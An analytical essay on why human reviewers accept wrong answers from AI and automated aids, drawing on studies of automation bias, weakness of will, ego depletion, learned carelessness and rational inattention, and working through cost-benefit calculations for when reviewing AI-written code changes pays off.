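People can also accept a wrong answer soon after starting work, before their attention has had time to decline. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with seven short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

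Some participants had access to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could consult it as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first study, which had 359 participants, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. They were also more confident (77%) than the people who worked alone (65%).

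Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. However, following a wrong answer doesn't show that someone failed to scrutinise it. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so a participant who had already decided on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having surrendered. Others may have read the explanation and found it convincing.

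In the third study, 450 people each did one puzzle without the chatbot and their other puzzles with it. Some received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was correct.

| | No incentive or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed a right answer after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
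| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the other group, and they also followed slightly more of the right ones. This means they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. So at least some of the people in the other group who accepted wrong answers could probably have rejected them if they had also had incentives and feedback.

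People given incentives and feedback still left a lot of their ability unused. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles they did alone but only 45.5% of those on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, so they would have done better on those by ignoring it. Lack of ability doesn't explain the gap, since the same people did both kinds of puzzle. A complete lack of motivation is also unlikely, because either the money had evidently made a difference to them or the feedback had got them to think harder.

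The accuracy figures also make the improvement look less specific to AI. Without incentives and feedback, the wrong answers reduced accuracy from 42.4% to 30.7%, so people lost about 28% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Incentives and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but wrong advice still made them lose about 29% of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

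The rejection rates, which seem more encouraging, cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. If incentives led people to solve a puzzle first and then check their answer with the chatbot, they would reject more of its mistakes, but partly because they were using it for a different purpose. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they include every puzzle, whether or not the participant opened the chatbot, and because the chatbot was set at random to be right or wrong.

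Another difficulty is that the same people received both the incentives and the feedback. A participant who follows the chatbot and learns that the answer was wrong has a reason to distrust it even without 20 cents at stake, because they have better information rather than stronger motivation. Feedback may also help people stay attentive. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) links periodic feedback to a smaller decline in vigilance over time, with an effect that depends on a person's cognitive ability. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need one group with only the money and another with only the feedback.

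The chatbot was also wrong half the time, which makes the experiment a poor model of a system that is usually right. A participant who followed it on four puzzles would get about two wrong on average, and with feedback would quickly notice. If it had been wrong once in a hundred times, the same person would probably have seen no errors. Participants without feedback were less able to discover how unreliable it was, and anyone used to chatbots that handle short puzzles well might reasonably have trusted this one. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational.

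### Half a minute or as long as they liked

Shaw and Nave's second study is evidence that a shortage of time doesn't explain why people followed the chatbot. Some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the others had as long as they wanted. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. Having enough time therefore wasn't sufficient to make them check, which matters for proposals to make reviewers wait before they can approve something.

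The time limit made the puzzles harder. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. Shaw and Nave also pooled all three studies to analyze cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. With the time limit, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit. They rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more often. People in a hurry could still doubt the chatbot, but they were much less likely to find the right answer.

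The nearly equal rates of following wrong answers may also hide an effect of hurry. People followed the chatbot's right answers less often under the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%), which is strange if hurry makes people defer to AI. Some may have opened the chatbot but run out of time before entering its answer. If this also happened with wrong answers, it would have lowered the 72.3% figure and hidden some extra deference among people who finished.

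### The price of checking

People may accept wrong answers because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which sometimes pointed to the wrong exit. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how easily people could use an explanation to check the AI's answer, and how much money they could earn.

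People relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made a difficult maze much easier to check, or when more money was at stake. People have little reason to use an explanation that takes as long to follow as the maze itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort it takes against its benefits, so overreliance isn't an unavoidable feature of human thinking.

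This is stronger evidence that people respond to the effort and rewards of checking than that they weigh them well. A lazy person would also check more when checking became easier or better rewarded. To judge whether people weigh them reasonably, we would need to know how often the AI was wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much the saved effort was worth.

A better AI system can also make checking seem less worthwhile. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with lower-quality AI.

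The recruiters with better AI had evidently not reached a limit, since similar people did more work when their AI was worse. If they had reduced their effort only to the level that was best for accuracy, they should have done at least as well as the others. They seem to have either trusted the AI too much or thought a few more correct assessments weren't worth the effort. The recruiters with worse AI also became better at working with it, perhaps because its mistakes gave them more reason to pay attention.

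Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects. That makes a simple lack of skill a less likely explanation, though experience can also leave people with firmer habits. Indifference to the work would be a surprising explanation, as it would be for complacency among experts.

### Having to answer for a decision

Accountability, like money, can raise the stakes. For *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some people doing a simulated flight task that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants were less likely than those who didn't have to answer for anything to overlook a problem that the automated aid had failed to report, or to follow the aid when it was wrong.

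So people could check the automation more carefully without a shorter session or a better display. But the instructions told them which part of the work mattered, so they may have shifted attention from other tasks without making more effort overall.

In contrast, an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998), found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

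The imposed accountability may have failed because airline pilots already answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's questions add little. The link with felt accountability is harder to interpret, because the researchers found it afterwards and didn't assign the feeling at random. Feeling responsible may lead pilots to check more, or careful pilots may describe themselves as responsible. Telling developers to take ownership of a change could be equally redundant if their names are already on the approval.

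### Why little of this is laziness

The reward experiments show that people often had some ability they weren't using. They provide much less evidence that people owed more effort or didn't care, both of which would have to be true to call them lazy.

Shaw and Nave's participants had agreed to take part in a study, which didn't give them a duty to check an AI system for anyone. They were free to use the chatbot as they saw fit, and most of the harm from a wrong answer was a lower score on a puzzle. Esterman's participants may have agreed to pay attention, but taking part for an hour doesn't commit a person to trying as hard as they can, and most employees don't owe that much effort either.

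A response to money also doesn't show that people had been indifferent. The developer in the earlier example, who turns back to reviewing when a crash seems likely, cared about the shop all along but had found something else that seemed more useful. Even conscientious people can therefore put in more effort when the stakes rise, so a response to a bonus doesn't distinguish them from indifferent people.

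In Shaw and Nave's studies, differences in belief, inclination and ability all predicted whether people accepted a wrong answer from AI, so several causes may be involved. For each standard deviation of additional trust in AI, the odds that a person would accept a wrong answer rather than reject it and solve the puzzle were about 4.4 times as high. The odds fell by about 54% for each standard deviation in how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and by 63% for each standard deviation on a short intelligence test. Even the measure closest to motivation covers only enjoyment of thinking, and someone who dislikes puzzles can still take great care over a customer's payment.

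Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, found a similar mixture in a survey of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Respondents described 936 examples of their own work and the obstacles to thinking critically about AI output. Lee and colleagues sorted these obstacles into awareness, motivation and ability. A person may not realise that an output needs checking, may lack the time or incentive to check it, or may not know the subject well enough to judge or improve it.

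Many of the answers grouped under motivation don't describe laziness. Someone who says they have too little time may be overloaded, and someone who says checking isn't part of their job is disputing that they have a duty to check. They could be wrong, but a manager would then have to make the duty clear before blaming them for ignoring it.

Self-reports probably understate laziness, because "I didn't have time" is easier to say than "I didn't care". A better test would raise the stakes for other people without giving the reviewer anything to gain. For example, a company could tell half of its developers that errors in a set of changes would charge elderly customers twice, and have the other half review the same changes without that information. The company would offer no bonus and keep individual results secret, so only developers who care about the customers would have a reason to read more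 carefully.

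## When people intend to review and do not

A developer may care about the customers, have enough time to read every change, and resolve each morning to do so, yet still approve changes unread every afternoon. Whether this is a lack of discipline, as most managers would call it, depends on what happens in the developer's mind between the morning and the afternoon.

### Two accounts of weak will

Philosophers have traditionally identified weakness of will with akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. A person acts akratically if they intentionally do one thing, believe they could do another, and judge that the other would be better, all things considered. The developer meets these conditions if they click "approve" while thinking they should read the change first.

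Richard Holton gives a different account in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003). He defines a resolution as an intention a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations they expect to feel later, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those inclinations. If the developer made the resolution because they knew they would be bored by three o'clock, and drops it at three o'clock out of boredom, they are weak-willed even if they have persuaded themselves by then that reading is pointless.

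| At three o'clock, the developer approves a change unread and | Akratic (Davidson) | Weak-willed (Holton) |
|---|---|---|
| still thinks they should read it | Yes | Yes |
| thinks, out of boredom, that reading it would be pointless | No | Yes |
| thinks they should read it, but never resolved to | Yes | No |
| has learned since the morning that another team tests every change | No | No |
| hasn't noticed that they stopped reading | No | No |

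Lack of discipline, defined as failing to carry out a resolution that one could have kept, is closer to Holton's account of weakness of will. Ordinary usage is looser. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May (2010) concluded from surveys that people consider both whether someone broke a resolution and whether they acted against their own judgment, and that neither is enough by itself. They also found that the morality of the action affects whether people call it weak-willed. A manager may therefore be quicker to see weakness in a developer who missed an error that overcharged customers than in one who missed an error that gave them a discount.

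The most common case is probably that boredom changes the developer's mind about whether review is needed. According to Carl Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks that when people give in to ordinary temptation, they typically change their judgement of what is best. That makes it hard to tell weakness from a sensible change of plan, because a bored developer and a well-informed one will both say that the code change is almost certainly fine. Holton argues that dropping a resolution because it rested on a false premise isn't weakness, unless the temptation itself produced the new belief.

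A developer who resolves every morning to read every change, having learned nothing new overnight, has not revised the plan. Someone who had discovered that the reading was unnecessary would not resolve to do it again. But the plan may still have been a bad one. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Continuing once the thirst became severe would be merely stubborn. Resolving to read every change to a button colour may be a milder example.

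The philosopher R. M. Hare would have denied that lack of discipline is a separate explanation. He held that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something will do it if they are physically and psychologically able. On this view, a developer who approves a change unread either was unable to read it or wasn't really convinced that they should, so the failure comes down to a capacity limit or something like laziness. But people often give in to temptation calmly, as the philosopher J. L. Austin observed in a different argument. A diner can take two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest without losing control, and approving a change unread takes even less passion.

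Each exception also looks harmless. Holton describes a smoker who wants to quit but thinks that no single cigarette will do much damage. Suppose 1% of changes contain an error, and the developer catches 80% of the errors in the changes they read. Approving one change unread then has a 0.8% chance of letting through an error they would have caught, but approving forty a week unread lets through about 16 such errors a year.

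### Whether willpower runs out

The resolution might fail in the afternoon because the developer has used up their willpower. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control works like a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this effect ego depletion. In one of their experiments, people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles.

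Hundreds of studies followed. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that their meta-analysis of the published studies found an effect of d = 0.62. Here d is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, not a reviewer's sensitivity, d′. With an effect of that size, about 73% of people who had not exerted self-control would outperform the average person who had. But another meta-analysis found that small studies had inflated the figure, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

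Two large replications then found very little effect. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that experts on the theory had suggested, such as crossing out the letter "e" in a text under easier or harder rules before attempting unsolvable puzzles. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06, which would turn the 73% into 52%, and was not statistically significant. The planned analysis left out 30% of the participants, most often because they made too many errors, weren't native speakers of the laboratory's language or used their phones against instructions. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08,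 which was significant but still tiny. A third replication, in 12 laboratories, found an effect of 0.10.

Defenders of the theory reply that these tasks were too short to deplete anyone. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay by one of them, describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue, which a quick experiment may not produce. *Revisiting ego depletion* (2025) supports this. Its 2,078 participants first spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task, looking away from a target when it appeared, and the effect on a later test of self-control was between 0.31 and 0.35. However, *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reported no evidence of depletion.

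If the effect appears only after forty minutes of hard visual work, it may just be tiredness. Michael Inzlicht makes that objection in the title of his essay *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*. Tiredness would still explain some bad afternoon reviews, but it would not be separate from the explanations already considered.

A developer whose willpower had run out could not keep a resolution to review, so the failure would come from a capacity limit rather than a lack of discipline. Holton, who accepted the early ego-depletion experiments and compared willpower to a muscle, thought that people nearly always give in before that point. Someone squeezing a handgrip lets go when it hurts, but could probably hold on for a few more seconds for a large sum of money. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), which defends ego depletion, also emphasises that people conserve their energy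 rather than exhaust it.

In *Does Depleting Self-Control Result in Poorer Vigilance Performance?*, Satterfield, Harwood and colleagues (2019) tested whether using up self-control makes people worse at sustained attention. One group typed a passage without any "e" or space, which required them to keep suppressing a habit, while another typed it normally. Both groups then did the same 12-minute vigilance task. Accuracy fell and responses slowed over time in both groups, but the first group did no worse on either measure and declined no faster. Satterfield and colleagues count this against the theory that attention drifts because self-control weakens. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if short tasks don't deplete self-control, the typing may not have depleted it either.

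### Learning that skipping is safe

People can also learn from experience to stop checking, without any failure of will. Reading a change takes a developer ten minutes and, when the output is usually right, nearly always turns up nothing. Skipping it saves that time and rarely has a consequence they notice. Suppose 1% of changes contain an error, and the person who approved the change hears about one error in twenty. A developer who approves forty changes a week without reading them will hear about a mistake roughly once a year.

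People who repeatedly skip precautions without consequence come to believe that nothing will go wrong and stop looking for signs that it might. The psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt called this learned carelessness.

Skipping review also removes the evidence that could correct this belief. Suppose the true error rate is either 1% or 10%. If a developer who catches 80% of errors reads 39 changes and finds nothing, that result is about 19 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. If they approve 39 changes unread and nobody complains, the lack of complaints is only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower rate. The developer may feel equally confident in both cases, but only the careful reading gives them much evidence that the error rate is low.

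Organisations can learn the same lesson. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although hot gas had damaged seals in the rocket boosters on earlier flights. Those shuttles had returned safely, and engineers and managers had gradually come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that the people involved were largely following their organisation's rules. In a software team, a newcomer who sees colleagues approve changes within seconds may learn that approval means only "no objection", and so never intend to read everything.

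Timing helps distinguish learned carelessness from weak will. People don't lose overnight what they have learned, so learned carelessness should build up over weeks and affect even the first review of the morning. A developer who reads carefully every morning but approves without reading every afternoon is more likely to be tired or giving in to boredom. The rise in approvals among GitHub reviewers, measured over months, fits learning better than a daily lapse, although better code could also explain it.

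### Training people on failures

If people learn to be careless because an aid keeps succeeding, seeing it fail should help more than being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) by having 24 people run a simulated process control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants could check each diagnosis by looking up the relevant readings. All of them knew the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training.

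People who had encountered failures later looked up more of the information they needed, but still not all of it. When the aid eventually gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had been checking least.

The result suggests that knowing about a possible failure affects people less than seeing one. The experience may have given them a more convincing idea of how often the aid failed, or practice in catching its failures. Either effect would be hard to explain if the untrained group had merely lacked discipline, since the training didn't ask anyone to try harder. But 24 people are too few to estimate reliably how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent. The benefit may also fade, because people should relax again after months of correct output. And if failures are much more common in training than at work, people may end up checking more than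 the system's reliability warrants.

### Boredom, absent-mindedness and trust

Some people monitor automation less well than others. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about how far people trust and rely on everyday automation such as cash machines. Prinzel and colleagues used it in 2001 with questionnaires on how easily people get bored and how often they have lapses such as forgetting why they went into a room. They found that these individual differences were related to how well people monitored an automated system.

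Such correlations don't show a failure of character. People don't choose to be easily bored, and forgetting why one went into a room is not a sign of indifference. Vigilance research has found that absent-minded people may detect as many signals as others by working harder. The complacency scale largely measures trust, a belief about machines, and people may score high on it because the machines they use have worked well. A trait that had a correlation of 0.3 with performance would also account for only 9% of the variation in performance between people.

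Questionnaires about self-control come closer to measuring discipline, but their results are mixed. *Individual Differences in Self-Control and Cognitive Resource Depletion During Sustained Attention*, a dissertation, found that self-control was unrelated to performance on a traditional vigilance task but related to performance on a task in which people respond to almost everything and have to hold back when a rare target appears. The second task is more like reviewing, where a developer approves one harmless change after another and has to stop at a bad one, so discipline may matter more for review than the traditional experiments suggest. But each decision in that task takes about a second and involves no reading.

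Temporary states may matter more than lasting traits. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that people's states predicted their performance on a surveillance task with several unmanned aircraft, while their traits did not. High distress was associated with poorer performance when the task was more demanding. If the same is true of code review, a manager would learn more by asking about a developer's current state than by giving them a personality test.

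### Exhortation, resolutions and checklists

Even if lack of discipline were the whole explanation, urging the developer to read every change would achieve little, since they already agree that they should. It might even do harm. Holton cites research in which people who concentrated on the benefits of resisting a temptation became more likely to give in, unless those benefits were much larger than the reward for giving in. Thinking about the benefits seems to make people reconsider whether to resist. A general reminder about quality could therefore lead a bored developer to weigh a tiny risk against ten minutes of tedium, whereas a warning about a change that could bring down the whole shop might strengthen their resolve.

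Specific resolutions should work better than general ones. Holton notes good evidence that resolutions are far less effective without a plan for carrying them out. A developer who resolves "if a change affects payments, I'll run it before I approve it" has already decided what to do about those changes, which "I'll review carefully" leaves open. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that an intention not to reconsider is as vulnerable to temptation as the intention it protects, so a developer who is bored enough may abandon both.

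Avoiding the temptation to skip a review may be easier than resisting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that planning ahead and getting outside support can work better than resisting in the moment, and suggests that the people who resist temptation best may have habits that stop it from arising. The developer could review payment changes at nine o'clock, before getting bored, and leave the button colours for the afternoon.

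A checklist reminds the developer of steps they might forget and makes skipping them more awkward, because ticking "I ran this change" without running it is a lie to colleagues, while approving a change unread breaks only a private resolution. But people can tick boxes as automatically as they approve changes, and once a whole team does so, nobody takes the tick as a statement of fact. It would be harder to fill in the form by habit if it had a blank space where the reviewer had to write what happened when they entered the same discount code twice.

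Even with perfect discipline, the developer would only review as well all day as they do in the morning. If they detect 60% of errors in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, discipline would raise the afternoon rate to 60%, and they would still miss 40% of errors. If all 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts had maintained the 17% detection rate from the early prompts, they would have blocked about 36 more dangerous commands but still approved more than 870.

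## When checking less is the right response

Even a developer disciplined enough to read every change may be wrong to do so. Reading takes time, and if nearly all the changes are sound, that time may be worth more than catching the few errors. Claiming that a developer checks too little therefore requires some idea of how much checking would be enough.

### Too little compared with what

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, argued in 2000 that a person is complacent only if they look less often than an ideal monitor would. Even an ideal monitor can't look at several things at once and will miss some signals, so a missed signal alone doesn't prove complacency. In *Complacency*, an article on accident investigations, the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor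 systems design".

How often an ideal monitor looks depends on what a look costs and what it might prevent. Suppose an online shop's payment system breaks down once every 50 hours on average, each hour of an unnoticed fault costs the shop $100, and a look at the payment log takes $1 worth of somebody's time. A person who looks every T hours spends 1/T dollars an hour on looking. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two looks, so it lasts T/2 hours before anyone sees it, and faults cost the shop (1/50) × 100 × T/2 = T dollars an hour. The total, 1/T + T, is lowest when T is 1. In general, the best interval is about

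T = √(2c / (λL)),

where c is the cost of a look, λ is the number of faults per hour and L is the loss for each hour that a fault goes unnoticed.

This ideal monitor notices faults half an hour late on average, and sometimes almost an hour late. If the system becomes four times as reliable, the best interval between checks doubles to two hours, and the average delay doubles to one hour. Someone who measured only the delay would conclude that monitoring had become twice as bad.

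*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the same kind of reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Its model assigns a cost to how people divide their attention. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than the others but became more efficient over time. The paper treats this improvement as evidence against complacency, which should have made them less efficient. Unlike in the payment example, the best strategy in this model was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. Whether someone counts as complacent therefore depends partly on which costs the analyst includes.

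### Attention that people buy

Economists have a more general theory of the same choice, called rational inattention. In this theory, people decide how much information to take in by weighing how much it would help their decisions against the attention it takes.

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models the limit on attention as a communication channel that can carry only a finite amount of information. If that capacity is fixed, raising the stakes on payment code will make a developer move attention there from other code, but the total will stay the same. In later versions of the theory, people can increase their total attention by making more effort, and they do so when more depends on it. Psychologists have argued over the same two explanations, capacity limits and motivation, and economists have found a way to test between them.

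In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018), Dean and Neligh showed 52 students screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. Correct answers earned points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize. Accuracy rose from 67% when a correct answer earned 5 points to 71% for 40 points, 72% for 70 and 75% for 95.

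Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, explain why a fixed capacity for attention can't produce this pattern. If the students' capacity were fixed, they could have used the same attention when playing for 5 points that made them 71% accurate when playing for 40. This would have taken no extra effort and won them more. Fixed capacity also failed to explain the results when people counted balls or picked out the most common shape. It did not clearly fail when they judged the size of an angle, where more money often didn't help. Perhaps people reach their limit on angles with little effort. Reading code is probably more like counting balls when the developer only has to follow each line, and more like judging angles when they don't understand the language.

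The evidence that people choose the *right* amount of attention is weaker. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of whether choices could be optimal for at least some cost of attention. In the experiment with the balls, 81% of the students passed, but passing required little more than accuracy that exceeded chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. A stricter version of the theory, in which the cost is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, fit the results poorly. It implies that someone who is 67% accurate for 5 points should be right practically every time for 95. Most people are more attentive when the stakes rise, but a company that doubles the stakes shouldn't expect attention to come close to doubling.

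People who use AI agents described similar adjustments in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), varying their oversight with the stakes, the time available, their confidence in the AI and their interest in the task. The first three are sensible reasons to adjust oversight, provided the confidence rests on evidence. Lack of interest isn't a good reason to check less, because an error in a dull change harms customers just as much. One participant called reduced oversight "more of a discipline problem", while another described deliberately engaging less when a task didn't deserve more effort.

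### The value of one review

A review of a finished change is worth doing if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the error rate, d is the detection rate, L is the loss that catching an error prevents, and c is the cost of the review. That cost includes the opportunity cost of the developer's attention. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, an error costs the shop $500 and a review costs $10, reviewing pays when the error rate is above 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. At an error rate of 5%, a review prevents $20 of losses on average. At 1% it prevents $4, so the shop loses $6 each time the developer does one.

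*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a similar condition into a model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. Its version also subtracts the cost of fixing an error and allows for repairs that fail. If 90% of the developer's repairs work and each attempt costs $100, catching an error is worth 0.9 × 500 − 100 = $350, and the threshold rises to about 3.6%. The model also implies that a tiny difference in how well people can verify output may change which way of working they choose, so a developer might abruptly stop checking without caring any less about the work.

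The developer can also read each change for less time instead of skipping it. In the search formula that Lijo borrows, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, another minute of reading after V minutes prevents losses of about p × 500 × (1/5) × e^(−V/5) dollars. If a minute costs $1, the best reading time is about 8 minutes when 5% of changes contain an error, 3.5 minutes at 2%, and zero at 1%. At 2%, a ten-minute review costs more than it saves, but a quick one is still worthwhile, so the developer should shorten reviews before starting to skip them.

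### How many clean reviews are enough

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that in experiments on rational inattention, the researcher knows what people believed at the start. The students in the experiment with the balls had been told the odds, but a developer has to estimate the error rate from experience.

If the error rate is exactly at the 2.5% threshold, a developer who catches 80% of errors will find one in 2% of changes. The chance of finding none in n changes is 0.98^n, which drops below 5% at n = 149. A common shortcut, dividing three by the rate, gives 3 / 0.02 = 150. So after about 150 reviews in a row with no errors found, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold, in the sense that a rate of 2.5% or more would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. At forty changes a week, that takes nearly four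 weeks. A developer who forgot that they miss one error in five would divide by 0.025 instead and stop at 120 reviews.

Thirty-nine clean changes, about a week's worth, are much weaker evidence, since an error rate of 2.5% would still give 39 clean changes in a row 45% of the time. If the developer finds one error, they need about 237 reviews in total to be equally confident.

This standard is stricter than the rule requires, because the rule depends on the expected error rate and not on the worst plausible one. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely would expect a rate of 2.5% after only 48 clean reviews. But stopping too early is harder to correct than stopping too late, since a developer who keeps reviewing keeps getting evidence.

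Good evidence for skipping review is easy to collect when errors are harmless. When more is at stake, the threshold is lower, and it takes more evidence to show that the error rate is below it. If an error costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.025%, and the developer would need 15,000 reviews that find no errors, which would take more than seven years at forty a week. When errors are disastrous, collecting enough evidence is practically impossible.

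Aerossurance describes a team of railway workers who had a near miss with a train close to Doncaster, England, in May 2015. Earlier they had walked back from their work site safely with trains still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, although one safe walk is almost no evidence about a risk of death. The team agreed that complacency had been a factor, and by Moray and Inagaki's standard they were probably right.

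### Where the calculation can mislead

The 150 reviews count as 150 pieces of evidence only if errors occur independently. Suppose an AI system makes no errors in nine weeks out of ten, but in the tenth it misunderstands how discount codes work and gets a quarter of its changes wrong. The average error rate is still 2.5%. Over four weeks, a developer has a 66% chance of seeing no bad week, so 150 clean reviews are weak evidence about the average. After the AI system is updated, clean reviews of the old version are similarly weak evidence about the new one.

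Averages are also misleading when errors are concentrated where they do the most damage. Suppose 90 of every 100 changes affect only the shop's appearance, and the other 10 affect payments. Appearance changes have an error rate of 1% and a loss of $100 per error, while payment changes have an error rate of 10% and a loss of $4,100 per error. The average error rate is 1.9% and the average potential loss is $500 per change, so a developer who used the averages would skip every review. But reviewing a payment change prevents $328 of losses on average, compared with 80 cents for an appearance change. The developer should review every payment change and hardly any of the others.

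The detection rate can also change, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) therefore argues that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive. If detection falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles from 2.5% to 5%. Under the rule, the company should then review less because the reviewer has become worse at it. That is correct if nothing can improve detection. Otherwise, the company should compare skipping the review with improving it.

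Another assumption is that the person who decides whether to review also bears the loss. The shop loses the $500, but if a missed error only leads to an awkward conversation that the developer would pay $20 to avoid, the developer's own threshold is 62.5%. In an illustrative example by Huang and colleagues, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so workers can act in their own interest and still leave the institution worse off than it was without AI. An economist would call a developer who uses the 62.5% threshold rational, but that developer also fits the definition of laziness if they have agreed to review code on the shop's behalf.

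Everyone can behave sensibly and still be poorly prepared for disasters. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) model people who can process only limited information and have to plan for different situations. These people are unprepared for an event if it is unlikely, it calls for a response unrelated to their usual one, and preparing for it is more useful when others have prepared too. An outage in the payment system could meet all three conditions. A developer gains little from learning the emergency procedure if nobody else on the team knows it.

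Finally, review does more than catch errors. A developer who reads changes learns how the program works, and if that is worth $4 a review, the net cost falls to $6 and the threshold to 1.5%. Colleagues who ask the AI system for changes may also check them more carefully before submitting if they expect someone to read them. The low error rate would then be partly a result of review and would rise if review stopped. This effect wouldn't show up in the 150 clean reviews, because the colleagues expected a reader throughout.

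### When finding nothing looks like good news

The developer estimates the error rate from the errors they find, so when they review less carefully, they think the output has improved. Suppose 5% of changes contain an error. A developer who catches 80% of errors finds 4 in every 100 changes, divides by 0.8 and correctly estimates a rate of 5%. If their attention slips and they catch only 30%, they find 1.5 errors in every 100 changes, but they still divide by 0.8 and estimate a rate of 1.9%. That is below the threshold, so they decide to review less, and then they find even fewer errors. Each step seems reasonable to the developer, but a careful review would still have prevented $20 of losses for $10.

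Something external has to interrupt mindless checking. Several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed that they had been checking mindlessly only when an output violated their expectations. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". But some users checked only surface signs, such as whether the application ran, and an error like the double discount doesn't affect those signs.

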